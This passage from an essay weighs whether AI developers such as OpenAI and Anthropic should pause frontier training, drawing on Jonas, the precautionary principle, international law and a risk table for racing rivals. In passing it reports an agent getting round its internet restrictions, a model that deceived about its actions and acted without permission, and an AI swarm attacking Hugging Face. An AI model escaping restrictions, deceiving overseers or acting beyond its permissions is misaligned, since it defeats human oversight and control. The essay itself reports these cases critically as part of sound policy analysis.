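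In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also shelved the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman said shelving Astra was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The training pause is better evidence of restraint than the shelving, since any company has a commercial reason not to sell a product that deceives its customers.

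That month OpenAI also proposed safety practices for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star." By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them and that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage.

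On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Jonas could have endorsed that position, which seeks to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence.

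So far, OpenAI has only proposed this burden of proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the company leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and a burden of proof means little if the developer both chooses the measure and reports the result.

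### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He says explicitly that pacing the frontier doesn't mean halting training. His proposal reflects a duty to reduce risk, which he weighs against AI's benefits.

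Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Jonas gave the opposite advice, to be most vigilant at the beginning, while people are still free to stop. Researchers can learn more from a late pause, but it is harder to get. For example, by the time Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic had sold shares to the public and had to consider their price.

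In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that developers can make the risk very small by choosing well. He is right that the odds depend on what people do. But developers who improve the odds are still gambling, and if the stake is humanity, Jonas's rule applies to the risk that remains.

Amodei also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof, since developers may continue until they are convinced that safety is impossible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes safe building is possible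 nor why Anthropic would notice if it weren't. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favor a pause that included everyone. The answer matters because the danger from authoritarian states is a reason against a unilateral pause, and the benefits of AI can't justify staking humanity's existence.

The law Amodei proposes is stricter than his reasons for it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training runs as well as releases, and companies could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A regulator could well refuse the laboratory's training run under such a law.

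Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) collects objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. They expect companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval." That would happen if regulators approved a run whenever they were unsure, but not if they refused it. The most important clause in such a law is therefore the one that specifies whether regulators must approve or refuse a run when they are unsure.

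President Trump has rejected any slowdown in AI development. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so he may not have meant machines that surpass people. Even so, his reason was a large gain, which Jonas never accepted as grounds for risking humanity's existence. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Jonas didn't allow a leader to take that risk even to save his own nation, let alone to win a competition.

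His refusal therefore fits none of the three readings. His administration has taken some smaller steps that Amodei welcomes, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could reduce the risk, but it doesn't require developers to delay any training run until there is evidence of safety.

### Do states already have a legal duty?

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and therefore binds states. They add that under human rights law, the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They point out that neither the European Union's AI Act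 nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly addresses the risk of extinction.

The most obvious weak point is the legal status of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate its exact scope. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A firmer basis might be states' older duty to take care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm in other countries.

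The right to life is better established, but a state owes it mainly to people under its jurisdiction, so a Kenyan would struggle to invoke it against the United States over a model trained in California. It also belongs to people who exist, so it does little for future generations. If an AI-designed drug made everyone sterile without killing anybody, humanity would end, but it isn't clear that anyone's right to life would have been infringed.

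Druzin and colleagues also start from the premise that the risk is "non-zero." That is true of nearly everything, so it can't by itself create a duty to regulate, as Manson's criticism of the catastrophe principle showed. Their case is stronger if it starts instead from the claim that the danger has a credible mechanism and some experimental support.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what a government should do about the laboratory. A government could claim to have fulfilled a duty to regulate by requiring companies to report accidents. The Rio version of the precautionary principle also requires only that governments not wait for proof of danger before acting, which is a weaker requirement than demanding proof of safety.

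The International Court of Justice did not go as far as Jonas even on nuclear weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake.

### When rivals carry on

Under the ban or the burden of proof, a developer has to stop even if its rivals continue. A competitor's recklessness isn't evidence that the developer's own model is safe. What rivals do matters only under the duty to minimise risk, and even that duty doesn't always favour going ahead.

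Suppose the laboratory's run has a 3% chance of ending humanity, and six months of safety work would lower this to 2%. A careless rival's run has a 5% chance. The laboratory will finish first if it starts now, but if it waits, the rival will finish first with probability q. The total risk depends on whether the first to finish prevents the other's run.

| The laboratory's choice | Risk if the first to finish prevents the other's run | Risk if the rival trains its model anyway |
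|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3% | about 7.9% |
| Wait six months | 2% + 3% × q | 6.9% |
| Give up the run | 5% | 5% |

In the middle column, giving up is the worst choice, and the laboratory should start now if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of overtaking it. In the right-hand column, giving up is the best choice and starting now is the worst, because the laboratory adds its own risk to the rival's, for a total of about 7.9% (1 − 0.97 × 0.95). A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to proceed therefore has to explain how its own run would stop the rivals' runs or make them safer.

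Amodei's explanation is that Anthropic pulls other companies toward better practices in a "Race to the Top." When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take more interest in the practice. This may well work for some practices. But in the right-hand column, the laboratory's influence would have to cut the rival's risk from 5% to about 3.1% to make taking part, even after waiting, as safe as giving up. Nobody has measured such an effect, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also induces others to race toward superintelligence.

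Anthropic also argues that developers who stopped training stronger models would lose the ability to do safety research. This is partly true, since they would learn less and less about new models by studying old ones. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight," so a company could do useful safety work for some time without training a stronger one.

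The usual description of this situation as a race also overlooks the possibility that each company would be willing to stop if the others did. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it thought safety impossible. If they mean this, each company could publish a binding promise to halt runs like the laboratory's once its named competitors made the same promise and admitted inspectors. The promise wouldn't require a company to halt anything until the others joined, so a company can't refuse to make it on the grounds that its rivals would overtake it.

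Some unilateral restraint is possible without such a promise. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, though Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and similar measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. A company's fear of falling behind is some excuse for the difference, but not for opposing rules that would bind everyone. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, the company failed in a duty it could have fulfilled without giving its rivals a lead.
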